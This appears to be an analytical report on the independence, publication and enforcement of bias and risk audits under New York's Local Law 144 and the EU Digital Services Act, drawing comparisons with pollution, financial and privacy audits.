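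More than a third of the results were still missing despite a legal duty, a public register and a large potential fine. Neglect, rather than an effort to hide failures, probably explains much of this, because drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which have less money at stake in the result. But sponsors register a trial around the time it starts, before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible. New York has no equivalent list of audits that have begun.

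### Redaction and delay in the EU

The first 19 services' audits were due by early September 2024, and the services then had three months to publish them. According to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), they published their risk assessments, which the law requires them to release with the audits, between 22 November and 4 December. Most of those assessments covered a period that had ended more than a year earlier.

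Delay makes a report less useful, but it doesn't make the published set look better than it is, since good and bad audits are equally late. Delay also makes a missing report harder to interpret, as with Temu and XNXX.com.

Redaction could bias the record, because a company can choose which passages to remove. According to the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, a company may remove only information that is confidential, would create significant security weaknesses, would undermine public security or could harm users. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. The company must justify each redaction to the Commission and the national regulator, and should mark the removed text visibly. The Commission may treat unjustified redactions as a breach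 of the law.

These rules would prevent a company from blacking out a negative conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. But the company may paraphrase the text where this is absolutely necessary to protect confidential information, and a reader may not be able to tell how much milder the paraphrase is than the original.

Most known redactions are in the platforms' own risk assessments, not in the audits. Albert found visible ones in the first assessments from TikTok and X, while most other services seemed to have published theirs in full. Bernard (2025) observed in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that a year later X was still redacting many of its content-moderation figures. Albert also pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a public report matches the version regulators received, and asked the Commission to clarify whether there were hidden redactions. The Commission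 can compare the two versions, so a company that made undisclosed cuts would be taking a considerable risk. So far, the public has probably lost more information because auditors gave no conclusion on duties under investigation than because audits were redacted.

### Three remedies

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file each audit with the enforcement agency before they use the tool. Employers would then gain much less by withholding an audit, since the agency would have the result even if they didn't post it. The agency could also compare what employers filed with what they published, as Turner and colleagues did with drug trials.

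The main objection is that an employer that fears a bad result may avoid having an audit at all. It could give the tool's score slightly less weight and claim that the law doesn't apply. A filing duty would therefore work much better if the law defined the covered tools more broadly. An employer could also test its tool privately and commission the official audit only when it expected a good result. DLA Piper already advises employers to have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally protects the lawyers' advice from disclosure to an opponent in court. Private testing is welcome when it leads the employer to fix the tool, but harmful if the employer only looks for more flattering data.

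The most common proposal is a central archive, which *Null Compliance*, *Auditing Work* and Gerchick and colleagues all recommend. Gerchick and colleagues want the agency to keep every version of an audit in a machine-readable format, so that no employer could quietly replace an old one. They cite the example of the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which collects audits of organisations that receive federal money. Tech Policy Press's searchable library partly serves this purpose for the DSA, but it depends on what the platforms have published.

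An archive would cost little and would solve the problem of overwritten audits, but it can't contain an audit that nobody submits. It would also make bad results easier for lawyers and competitors to search for, which some companies already feared in 2023, according to Fleischer-Black. If filing were voluntary, employers might therefore publish fewer unfavourable audits. The city should make filing compulsory before it creates an archive, or at the same time.

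The third remedy is to protect employers that publish. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a promise that an employer will not face liability because of an audit it published under a local law. A safe harbour would directly address employers' reason for withholding audits. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few reasons for an employer to avoid a bad ratio. If courts could not consider the published figures, an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 every year and keep using the tool, and rejected applicants would lose some of their best evidence.

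A narrower version would protect an employer only for a limited time, and only if it published the audit and then reduced the disparity. New York City could not offer even this on its own, because a city can't waive claims under federal or state law. It could more easily penalize employers that don't publish their audits, by collecting the daily fines it already has the power to seek.

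## How independent are the auditors?

Under both the New York and EU laws, a company normally chooses its own auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. Both laws ban some conflicts of interest, and the EU's bans more of them. X, the social network, replaced the auditor that had been most critical in the first EU round with one that withheld its opinion on X's handling of systemic risk. Most platforms have kept their auditors, though. An American case involving Facebook suggests that even a fairly independent auditor can miss a serious problem if its test is too narrow.

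### What the rules forbid

| | Local Law 144 | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or vendor | No conflict of interest with the company |
| Other work for the client | The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool; no specific ban on other services | No non-audit services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
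| Fee | No specific rule | Must not depend on the result |
| Rotation | None | A new auditor after ten years in a row |

New York's rule disqualifies an engineer who helped build the tool, but it doesn't clearly disqualify a consultant who advises an employer on its hiring data in March, audits the tool in June and sells the employer a plan to reduce bias in July. The EU's ban on related services would prevent this.

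The EU still allows auditors to do other work for the same client. EY, which audited Google's and Meta's platforms in the first round, also audited both groups' annual accounts. BDO says in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, that it also provides X with "related permissible professional services", but does not list them. FTI Consulting declared in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the first audit of X, that nobody on the audit team had worked on an X matter in the previous 12 months. Article 37 applies to the whole auditing organisation, so this declaration covers only part of what the law requires. FTI added that it had checked the firm for conflicts, but the company hiring the auditor is the first to judge whether such a declaration is adequate.

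Neither law addresses an auditor's financial interest in being rehired. If a platform pays €1 million for each annual audit, the DSA bars it from making that fee depend on a good result. But the platform can replace the auditor after any audit, and an auditor that keeps the client for the full ten years earns €10 million. Field experiments in other industries suggest that incentives like this affect what auditors report.

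### Auditors who also sell advice

The interviews in *Auditing Work* show that New York's rule leaves much undecided in practice. Only 16 of the 42 people invited took part, and some auditors with published reports did not, so the sample may not be typical.

The interviewees offered four kinds of service:

- preparing a company for an audit, for example by organising its data;
- conducting the audit and writing the report;
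- advising the company on how to reduce bias;
- certifying that someone had conducted an audit properly.

Many of them combined several services, and they disagreed on which ones made someone an auditor. One person who prepared companies for audits rejected the title, believing that an auditor should be an independent authority whose work nobody treats as advice. Others thought they could advise a client and still be independent under the law. Two pointed out that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditors of public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services. Local Law 144 has no equivalent restriction.

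Advice can also pay better than auditing. Two interviewees said they earned more from preparing companies for audits and other AI laws than from helping with the audit alone. *Auditing Work* concludes that these extra services are becoming the main business for many firms. A firm hoping to sell a client a year of consultancy has a reason to avoid a harsh audit. The study has no evidence that any interviewee softened a report for this reason, but few auditors would admit to doing so in an interview.

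Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had conducted early audits in-house because they considered another department independent. An in-house audit would not satisfy the city's final rule.

### Can an auditor be too distant?

Some auditors argued that the law should allow more contact with clients. One said that auditors needed to help clients manage their data better in order to do a better audit. Some clients' records were poor enough to make this plausible. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female. An auditor who accepted that assumption would have produced an official-looking ratio from invented data.

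Trust can also help an auditor get information. One interviewee said some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. Another compared the process to the stages of grief, in which clients first insist they must have sent the wrong data. A client is probably more willing to get past that stage with an auditor it knows.

This is a good argument for giving employers expert help before the audit, but a weaker one for letting the same firm provide both the help and the audit, because the firm would then be checking data it had helped prepare. An employer could hire one firm to put its records in order and another to calculate the ratios. The extra cost would matter to a small employer, but much less to a bank with thousands of applicants.

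New York's auditors also depend on vendors, which often hold the data, but the law does not require them to hand it over. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. A vendor that can delay or restrict access has some power over the audit even if it has never paid the auditor. Requiring vendors to cooperate would help more here than stricter rules on auditors' finances, although *Auditing Work* notes that the city has limited jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere.

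### A small market

Eleven auditors produced the 44 New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Albert found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the first 19 audits in the EU. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

The large accounting firms can afford to lose a platform as a client more easily than a small specialist can, and they have reputations to protect with everyone else. But all three coordinate through the European Contact Group, which favours withholding opinions during Commission investigations. This gives platforms plenty of choice if they want an auditor that follows this approach, and may make it hard for a regulator to get a second view.

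*Auditing Work* recommends clear standards for independence and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This would be particularly useful in New York, where anyone who meets the independence test can offer audits without a licence or accreditation.

### X replaces its auditor

In December 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over several duties, including managing systemic risk. FTI began its audit the following March and finished in August 2024. It gave negative conclusions on parts of X's risk assessment and on its measures to reduce risk.

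FTI Consulting wanted X to assess the risks of each of its recommender systems separately. It also found that X judged the success of its controls by how much prohibited content users reported after X's systems had missed it. FTI considered this too little evidence that X's measures were reducing risk, and it could not confirm that X had changed its algorithms to address the identified risks.

X responded in September with its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), which has 37 numbered entries. It had acted on or accepted many of the recommendations. For example, it repaired a faulty contact page and agreed to break down its content-moderation accuracy figures by language. But it declined FTI's recommendations on the two risk-management duties where FTI had reached negative conclusions. X said it would wait for the Commission's decision, arguing that the investigation was still under way,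 that the meaning of the law was uncertain, and that the decision might conflict with FTI's findings.

This was a reasonable argument against an expensive redesign that X might later have to undo, but a poor reason not to assess the recommender systems in the meantime, since X's duty to assess its risks continued during the investigation.

X gave the same reason for not improving the search function in its public advertisement archive. FTI had judged the archive largely compliant but hard to use, and recommended letting people search several countries at once. In December 2025, the Commission found X in breach over the archive, researchers' access to public data and its misleading blue checkmarks, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. X then promised better search features. FTI, the auditor X replaced, had also passed X on researchers' access, so it had been more lenient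 than the regulator on two of the three matters.

By March 2025, X had hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations that the Commission was investigating, including the two on which FTI had criticised X's risk management. BDO wrote that, without these ten gaps, its negative overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". X (2025) repeated this in its official response, which contained no recommendations for X to implement.

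X had fixed some of the problems FTI found, so BDO would have had fewer criticisms even if it had used the same tests. The protection of minors is a more revealing comparison because it was not among the ten obligations. FTI had given X a negative conclusion for accepting users' stated ages unless it had evidence to the contrary, and had recommended age verification. X declined, saying that few of its users were minors, that the Commission was preparing guidelines, and that FTI's proposed standard would involve collecting more personal data. A year later, BDO did not give a negative conclusion on this duty. X may have added other protections, but it can't have been responding to the Commission's final guidelines, which came out after the period BDO examined.

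### Was this opinion shopping?

Opinion shopping means replacing a critical auditor with one expected to be more lenient. Albert argues that X could have predicted BDO's approach from BDO's membership of the European Contact Group. The timing of X's switch from FTI to BDO is consistent with opinion shopping, but X's motive remains unproven. FTI might have been too expensive or unwilling to continue, or X might have wanted an auditor that used ISAE 3000, as most other platforms' auditors did.

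BDO may have acted in good faith. It followed its industry's guidance and would probably have done the same for another client in the same position. A company can therefore get the opinion it wants by choosing an auditor whose honest approach suits it. The DSA's rules on fees and prior services do not prevent this.

The case shows that a platform can decline a critical auditor's recommendations, change auditors and receive no opinion on the same duties the next year, but not that this is common. Of the first 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round. Sixteen of the 19 had received negative overall opinions, so at least 14 kept an auditor that had given them one. Pornhub also kept FTI after its first negative finding on the protection of minors.

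A low replacement rate doesn't prove that auditors are independent. If auditors avoid serious criticism because they fear losing the contract, their clients have no reason to replace them. Negative overall opinions are also a weak test, because a single minor breach is enough to cause one. A better test would be whether auditors who criticise a platform's risk management or recommender systems lose their clients more often than those who only find late paperwork. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk management, so we can't tell from the first two rounds.

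EU law could require a platform to appoint its auditor for several years and to get the Commission's consent before ending the contract early. Auditors could still rotate, as other EU audit rules require to protect independence, but platforms would find it harder to dismiss one after a bad report.

The European Commission has tightened the rules for one further audit of X. Under the action plan described in its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), an external auditor must examine X's changes to its advertising archive and researchers' access. X must implement every recommendation, so it can't decline them as it did in 2024. The European Board for Digital Services still considered the audit measures insufficient. The Commission responded by clarifying several points for X to consider, but did not say in its announcement who will choose the auditor.

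### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a case accusing Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. Unlike Local Law 144 or the DSA, the order required a regulator to approve the assessor.

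PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2013 to February 2015 and again for the following two years, and both times found them to be working effectively. During the first period, a personality-quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, although only about 270,000 people had installed it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of Facebook's rules. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015, during the second period.

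The order asked PwC to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were appropriate and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. PwC tested the controls itself, but it based its opinion on the privacy programme that Facebook's managers had set out in a written assertion, so it relied heavily on Facebook's account of what the programme was supposed to do. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray stressed that such an assessment is much weaker than an audit against an outside standard.

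This helps explain how PwC could have missed the problem. At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about the friends of people who installed them, so Kogan's app could gather most of its data without bypassing any control. Facebook also relied largely on app developers to obey its rules about what they did with the data. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook followed its own procedures could have found that it did, and missed that an app could collect data on millions of people who had never installed it.

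PwC had seen signs of a related weakness in 2013. The New York Times reported in 2018 that PwC had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether two device makers, Microsoft and BlackBerry's manufacturer, complied with its data policies. PwC's overall conclusion was still favourable, and this finding was blacked out in the public version of the assessment. It is hard to tell from the redacted reports whether PwC was too deferential or merely kept to a narrow assignment.

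BDO's audit of X had a similar structure. BDO's report made X responsible for interpreting the obligations, developing benchmarks where needed and asserting that it complied. BDO also disclaimed responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law allowed. Such terms are common in assurance work, but they give the company considerable influence over the test even when the auditor has no improper financial interest.

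In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the 2012 order and changed the rules for the company's assessor. The new order lets the FTC remove the assessor as well as approve it. It also requires the assessor to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and forbids it to rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.

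## Do audits become more truthful when the audited company no longer picks and pays the auditor?

The best evidence that audits become more truthful when the company no longer picks and pays the auditor comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. But the experiment also introduced checks on the auditors' work, which may have mattered as much as the auditors' independence. Reforms in Italy and South Korea that changed only who picks the auditor have had mixed results.

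### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that were in some ways stricter than New York's or the EU's. Auditors needed recertification every two years and had to give up a client after three years, compared with ten under the DSA. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report.

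The plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly looked at them.

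The researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that owed this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
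- **Fixed pay from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported, from money raised for the study.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

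To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, a measure of how widely they varied. If an auditor reported 150, the engineers found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was -0.5. The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers check both groups of auditors' reports against independent measurements.

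### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors invented figures that would show compliance without attracting attention.

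Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They under-reported pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, an error of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and reduced average under-reporting by about 70%. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

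The same firms reported differently under the new rules, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain this improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. A firm's reputation would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a particular report was true.

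About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also affected by a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings shrinks it by between a third and a half.

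The share of readings within the legal limits rose from 57% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or had utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

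About 30% of plants failed to submit an audit each year under the new rules, roughly the same share as under the old ones. Better auditors can't help if a company avoids being audited, which is already a serious problem in New York.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of each part of the package. Every plant under the new rules got all the parts together, except the accuracy payments, which began for all of them in the second year. Testing each part separately would have required a much larger sample.

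Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. With only a higher fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or returned some of it to their clients. With only repeat measurements, they would still have gained customers by being lenient. With only random assignment, they would still have been paid too little to afford the measurements.

Two comparisons suggest that auditors become more honest when someone may catch them, even if the company still picks and pays them. When the accuracy payments began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the old ones. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after the engineers had recently checked their work there. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

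Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide policy in 2015. Software makes the match, so neither officials nor auditors choose it, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines. Another clause refers to audits that a company assigns, so it is unclear how much choice of auditor companies will keep.

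### Changing only who picks the auditor

Italy provides a test of random assignment without the other parts of the Gujarat package. Until 2012, Italian towns chose their own budget auditors. After that, a lottery chose each town's next auditor when the current one's three-year term expired, so some towns switched up to three years before others. National limits on auditors' pay stayed the same.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studied 5,603 municipalities and found that assigning auditors by lottery almost eliminated reappointments, which had previously followed 57% of terms. Municipalities with a randomly assigned auditor increased their net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where mayors were more likely to have influenced their auditors.

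Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They counted transfers from other levels of government in the surplus, while Vannutelli left them out. They also compared the towns with municipalities in regions the reform did not cover, which Vannutelli excluded. These differences may explain the opposite results.

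Both studies nevertheless present their results as a success for random assignment. Vannutelli argues that auditors made towns manage their money better, while Barone and colleagues argue that auditors stopped towns from hiding how badly they were doing. Either or both could be true. But the figures alone are weak evidence for the reform if better and worse figures can both count in its favor. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings showed whether a higher pollution figure meant a more honest auditor or a dirtier plant.

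Barone and colleagues tried to detect dishonesty with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many genuine sets of numbers. The digit 1 comes first about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%, and people who invent figures often get these proportions wrong. Randomly assigning auditors had no detectable effect on this measure across Italy as a whole, but the signs of manipulation decreased in the Centre and South.

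South Korea's results are also mixed. A listed company there may choose its auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim link this system to better financial reporting, which they measure mainly by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year. But *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025), which examined companies on the country's two main stock markets from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor, though it improved where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. The Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reported that research for the Korean financial regulator found no clear improvement from a package of reforms that included this system.

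One plausible explanation is that a new auditor takes time to understand a complicated company. An auditor who has grown too close to a client may be worth replacing despite this, but one who has served only a couple of years may not be. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have a lot to learn. The current abstract of Vannutelli's study also reports larger effects from auditors with more expertise. Learning to audit a platform's recommender system is much harder than learning to audit a factory's chimney, so assigning auditors by yearly lottery would probably be a mistake under the DSA.

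### When customers can choose a lenient tester

Vehicle emissions testers can still have a financial reason to pass cars when the state fixes the fee but customers choose the tester. In New York State, private garages conduct the tests for about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't charge more for a pass, but it can lose a customer by failing a car, and a driver may spend over $2,000 a year on service and repairs.

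Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only about 7% of cars failed, this meant that garages passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed.

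The effect remained after the researchers accounted for neighbourhood, mileage, age and model. It did not appear at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. It was also stronger for cars whose test results were easier to manipulate. The study is observational, but leniency towards customers explains the pattern better than the possibility that cars near clusters of garages were simply cleaner.

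The DSA bars platforms from paying more for a favourable audit, and New York's fixed price for emissions tests likewise stopped drivers from paying garages more for a pass. But an auditor who wants next year's contract can still have a reason to be lenient, just as a garage does when it wants a driver's future repair work. Inspections may not remove that incentive either. New York's garages had it even though the state's motor vehicle department conducted almost 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, including at least one at every garage.

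Credit ratings raise a similar problem, because the company issuing a bond often pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn that found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The agencies were competing for issuers, who wanted high ratings, although investors needed accurate ones.

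### Inspecting auditors without replacing them

In American financial auditing, companies still pick and pay their auditors, and oversight relies more on inspection. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected audit firms, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also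 affect audits, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's. Even with inspections, the board found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, although it chooses many of those audits because they look risky.

An inspector who checks only whether an auditor followed the required procedure can also miss a fraud. For years, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, regularly audited PIP's quality system, but PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

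The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, unless it had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, so it is disputed whether the firm did everything the law required. But a certifier could have met the general duties the EU court described without ever opening an implant. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical silicone with the number of implants it sold might have exposed the fraud without any laboratory test.

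### Which algorithmic audits could someone check in this way?

Gujarat's repeat measurements worked because a second person could go back to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. Some algorithmic audits can be checked in the same way, but not audits of the DSA's broadest duties.

| What the auditor examines | Can a second auditor measure it again? | Is there a fixed limit? |
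|---|---|---|
| Impact ratios for a hiring tool | Yes, with access to the original records | Not in Local Law 144; the four-fifths rule is a rough guide |
| Whether a user's choice to turn off profiling lasts | Yes, with test accounts | Yes, the option either stays off or doesn't |
| Whether a platform shows profiling-based ads to users it knows are minors | Yes, with advertising records or test accounts | Yes, the law bans them |
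| How quickly a platform answers complaints | Yes, from a fresh sample | Only if someone defines "timely" |
| Whether measures against election risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" | Only in part; the conclusion is a judgement | No |

Recalculating the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits would be easy, since each is a simple division, but it would catch only arithmetic errors. The engineers in Gujarat took new samples from the plant instead of recalculating the auditor's figures. A comparable check in New York would require getting the applicants' records directly from the vendor that holds them. Without those records, a second auditor could confirm a ratio based on random test scores.

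The city would also have to clarify what its rule leaves open, such as which of a tool's tiers count as selected. Until it did, two honest auditors could report different ratios, so it would be unfair to base their pay on accuracy. A second auditor also couldn't determine the race or sex of applicants who never disclosed it.

Researchers could already use a cheaper method from the Gujarat study. If employers or auditors adjust their data until the ratios look acceptable, published ratios should bunch just above 0.8, as pollution readings in Gujarat bunched just below the limit. Gerchick and colleagues have released the data needed to check for this. The check would work best on large groups, because ratios for small groups vary a lot by chance. A cluster would be a reason to examine the underlying records, but it would not prove cheating.

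Auditors' work can be checked even though recommender systems change between one test and the next. Pollution also varies from day to day, and the researchers in Gujarat dealt with that by averaging many readings taken close together. Two audit teams could run the same test on a platform in the same week, each with its own set of accounts. If one team repeatedly found fewer problems than the other, the regulator would have reason to investigate that team's work.

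The greater difficulty is that a company may recognise the test. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could detect a laboratory test and change how the cars behaved, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains. A second laboratory test could have produced the same wrong result. A platform could likewise treat suspected test accounts differently from real users. Auditors under the DSA have a right to the company's data, so they could compare what the platform showed test accounts with records of what it showed ordinary users.

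A second auditor can check only part of whether a platform has met its duty to reduce systemic risks. It could count how often a recommender showed false claims about voting, but two honest auditors might still disagree about whether the platform had done enough to stop them. If the regulator paid auditors for agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's opinion or follow their industry's usual view. More specific standards would help, and the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors already do.

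Random assignment could still remove an auditor's fear that criticising a client will lose its business, even where nobody can verify the auditor's conclusion. It would also have stopped X from choosing its own replacement for FTI. But a lottery needs enough good auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while three accounting firms dominated the first DSA audits. Their industry body recommends withholding opinions on duties under investigation, so a draw would usually have produced an auditor that followed this advice. Random assignment would make little difference to the auditing of those duties unless the Commission rejected the practice or brought in auditors who don't follow it.

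## What happens after an audit finds a problem?

In New York, an audit that finds a problem usually has no consequence that outsiders can see. The city's enforcement agency found one potential violation in a set of companies, and state reviewers found at least 17 in the same set. No case against an employer seems to have become public since. The European Commission has imposed large fines under the DSA, but it opened those investigations before the companies' first audits were complete. The clearest example of outside review accompanying a real change to an algorithm comes from the United States, where a court order set numerical targets for Meta's delivery of housing advertisements.

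### One problem or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls and rechecked some of the department's work. Timko and Schmidt summarise the results in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The state may also have examined some of DCI's own audits.

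The department checked 32 companies whose published audits researchers had already found, and identified one instance of non-compliance. Among the same companies, the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published something, so the department was checking documents anyone could read.

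The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such checks and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The complaints system was no better. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

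The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But it would have received few complaints whether or not employers were complying, because the helpline lost most of them.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all 17 potential violations, although it might look at some.

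The department's refusal to search for violations matters most, because better complaint handling can't help candidates who don't know they have grounds to complain. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to search on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the law does allow such searches, but that the department rarely conducts them. If the Comptroller is right, the city could begin searching without amending the law.

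### Has the city brought a case since?

Sam Levine took over the department in January 2026, a month after the Comptroller's review came out, and quickly began bringing cases. The law firm Gibson Dunn's April survey, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company over unpaid wages and a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms. The department also won a judgment for more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees.

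The survey included no cases under Local Law 144, and no such case seems to have become public by early December 2026. The department may have acted privately. WilmerHale notes that the department's first contact with a company may be a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, and an employer that responds by posting an audit may never appear in a press release.

The absence of cases probably reflects a lack of evidence rather than timidity. A job seeker who paid an illegal fee knows it and may have a receipt, but one rejected by an unaudited tool usually has no evidence. Levine has set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), so Local Law 144 cases may follow. They would be most useful against employers that have published nothing, since fines for faulty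 tables would give other employers another reason not to publish.

Even a successful case might only produce an audit, since the law has no pass mark.

### How platforms answer their auditors

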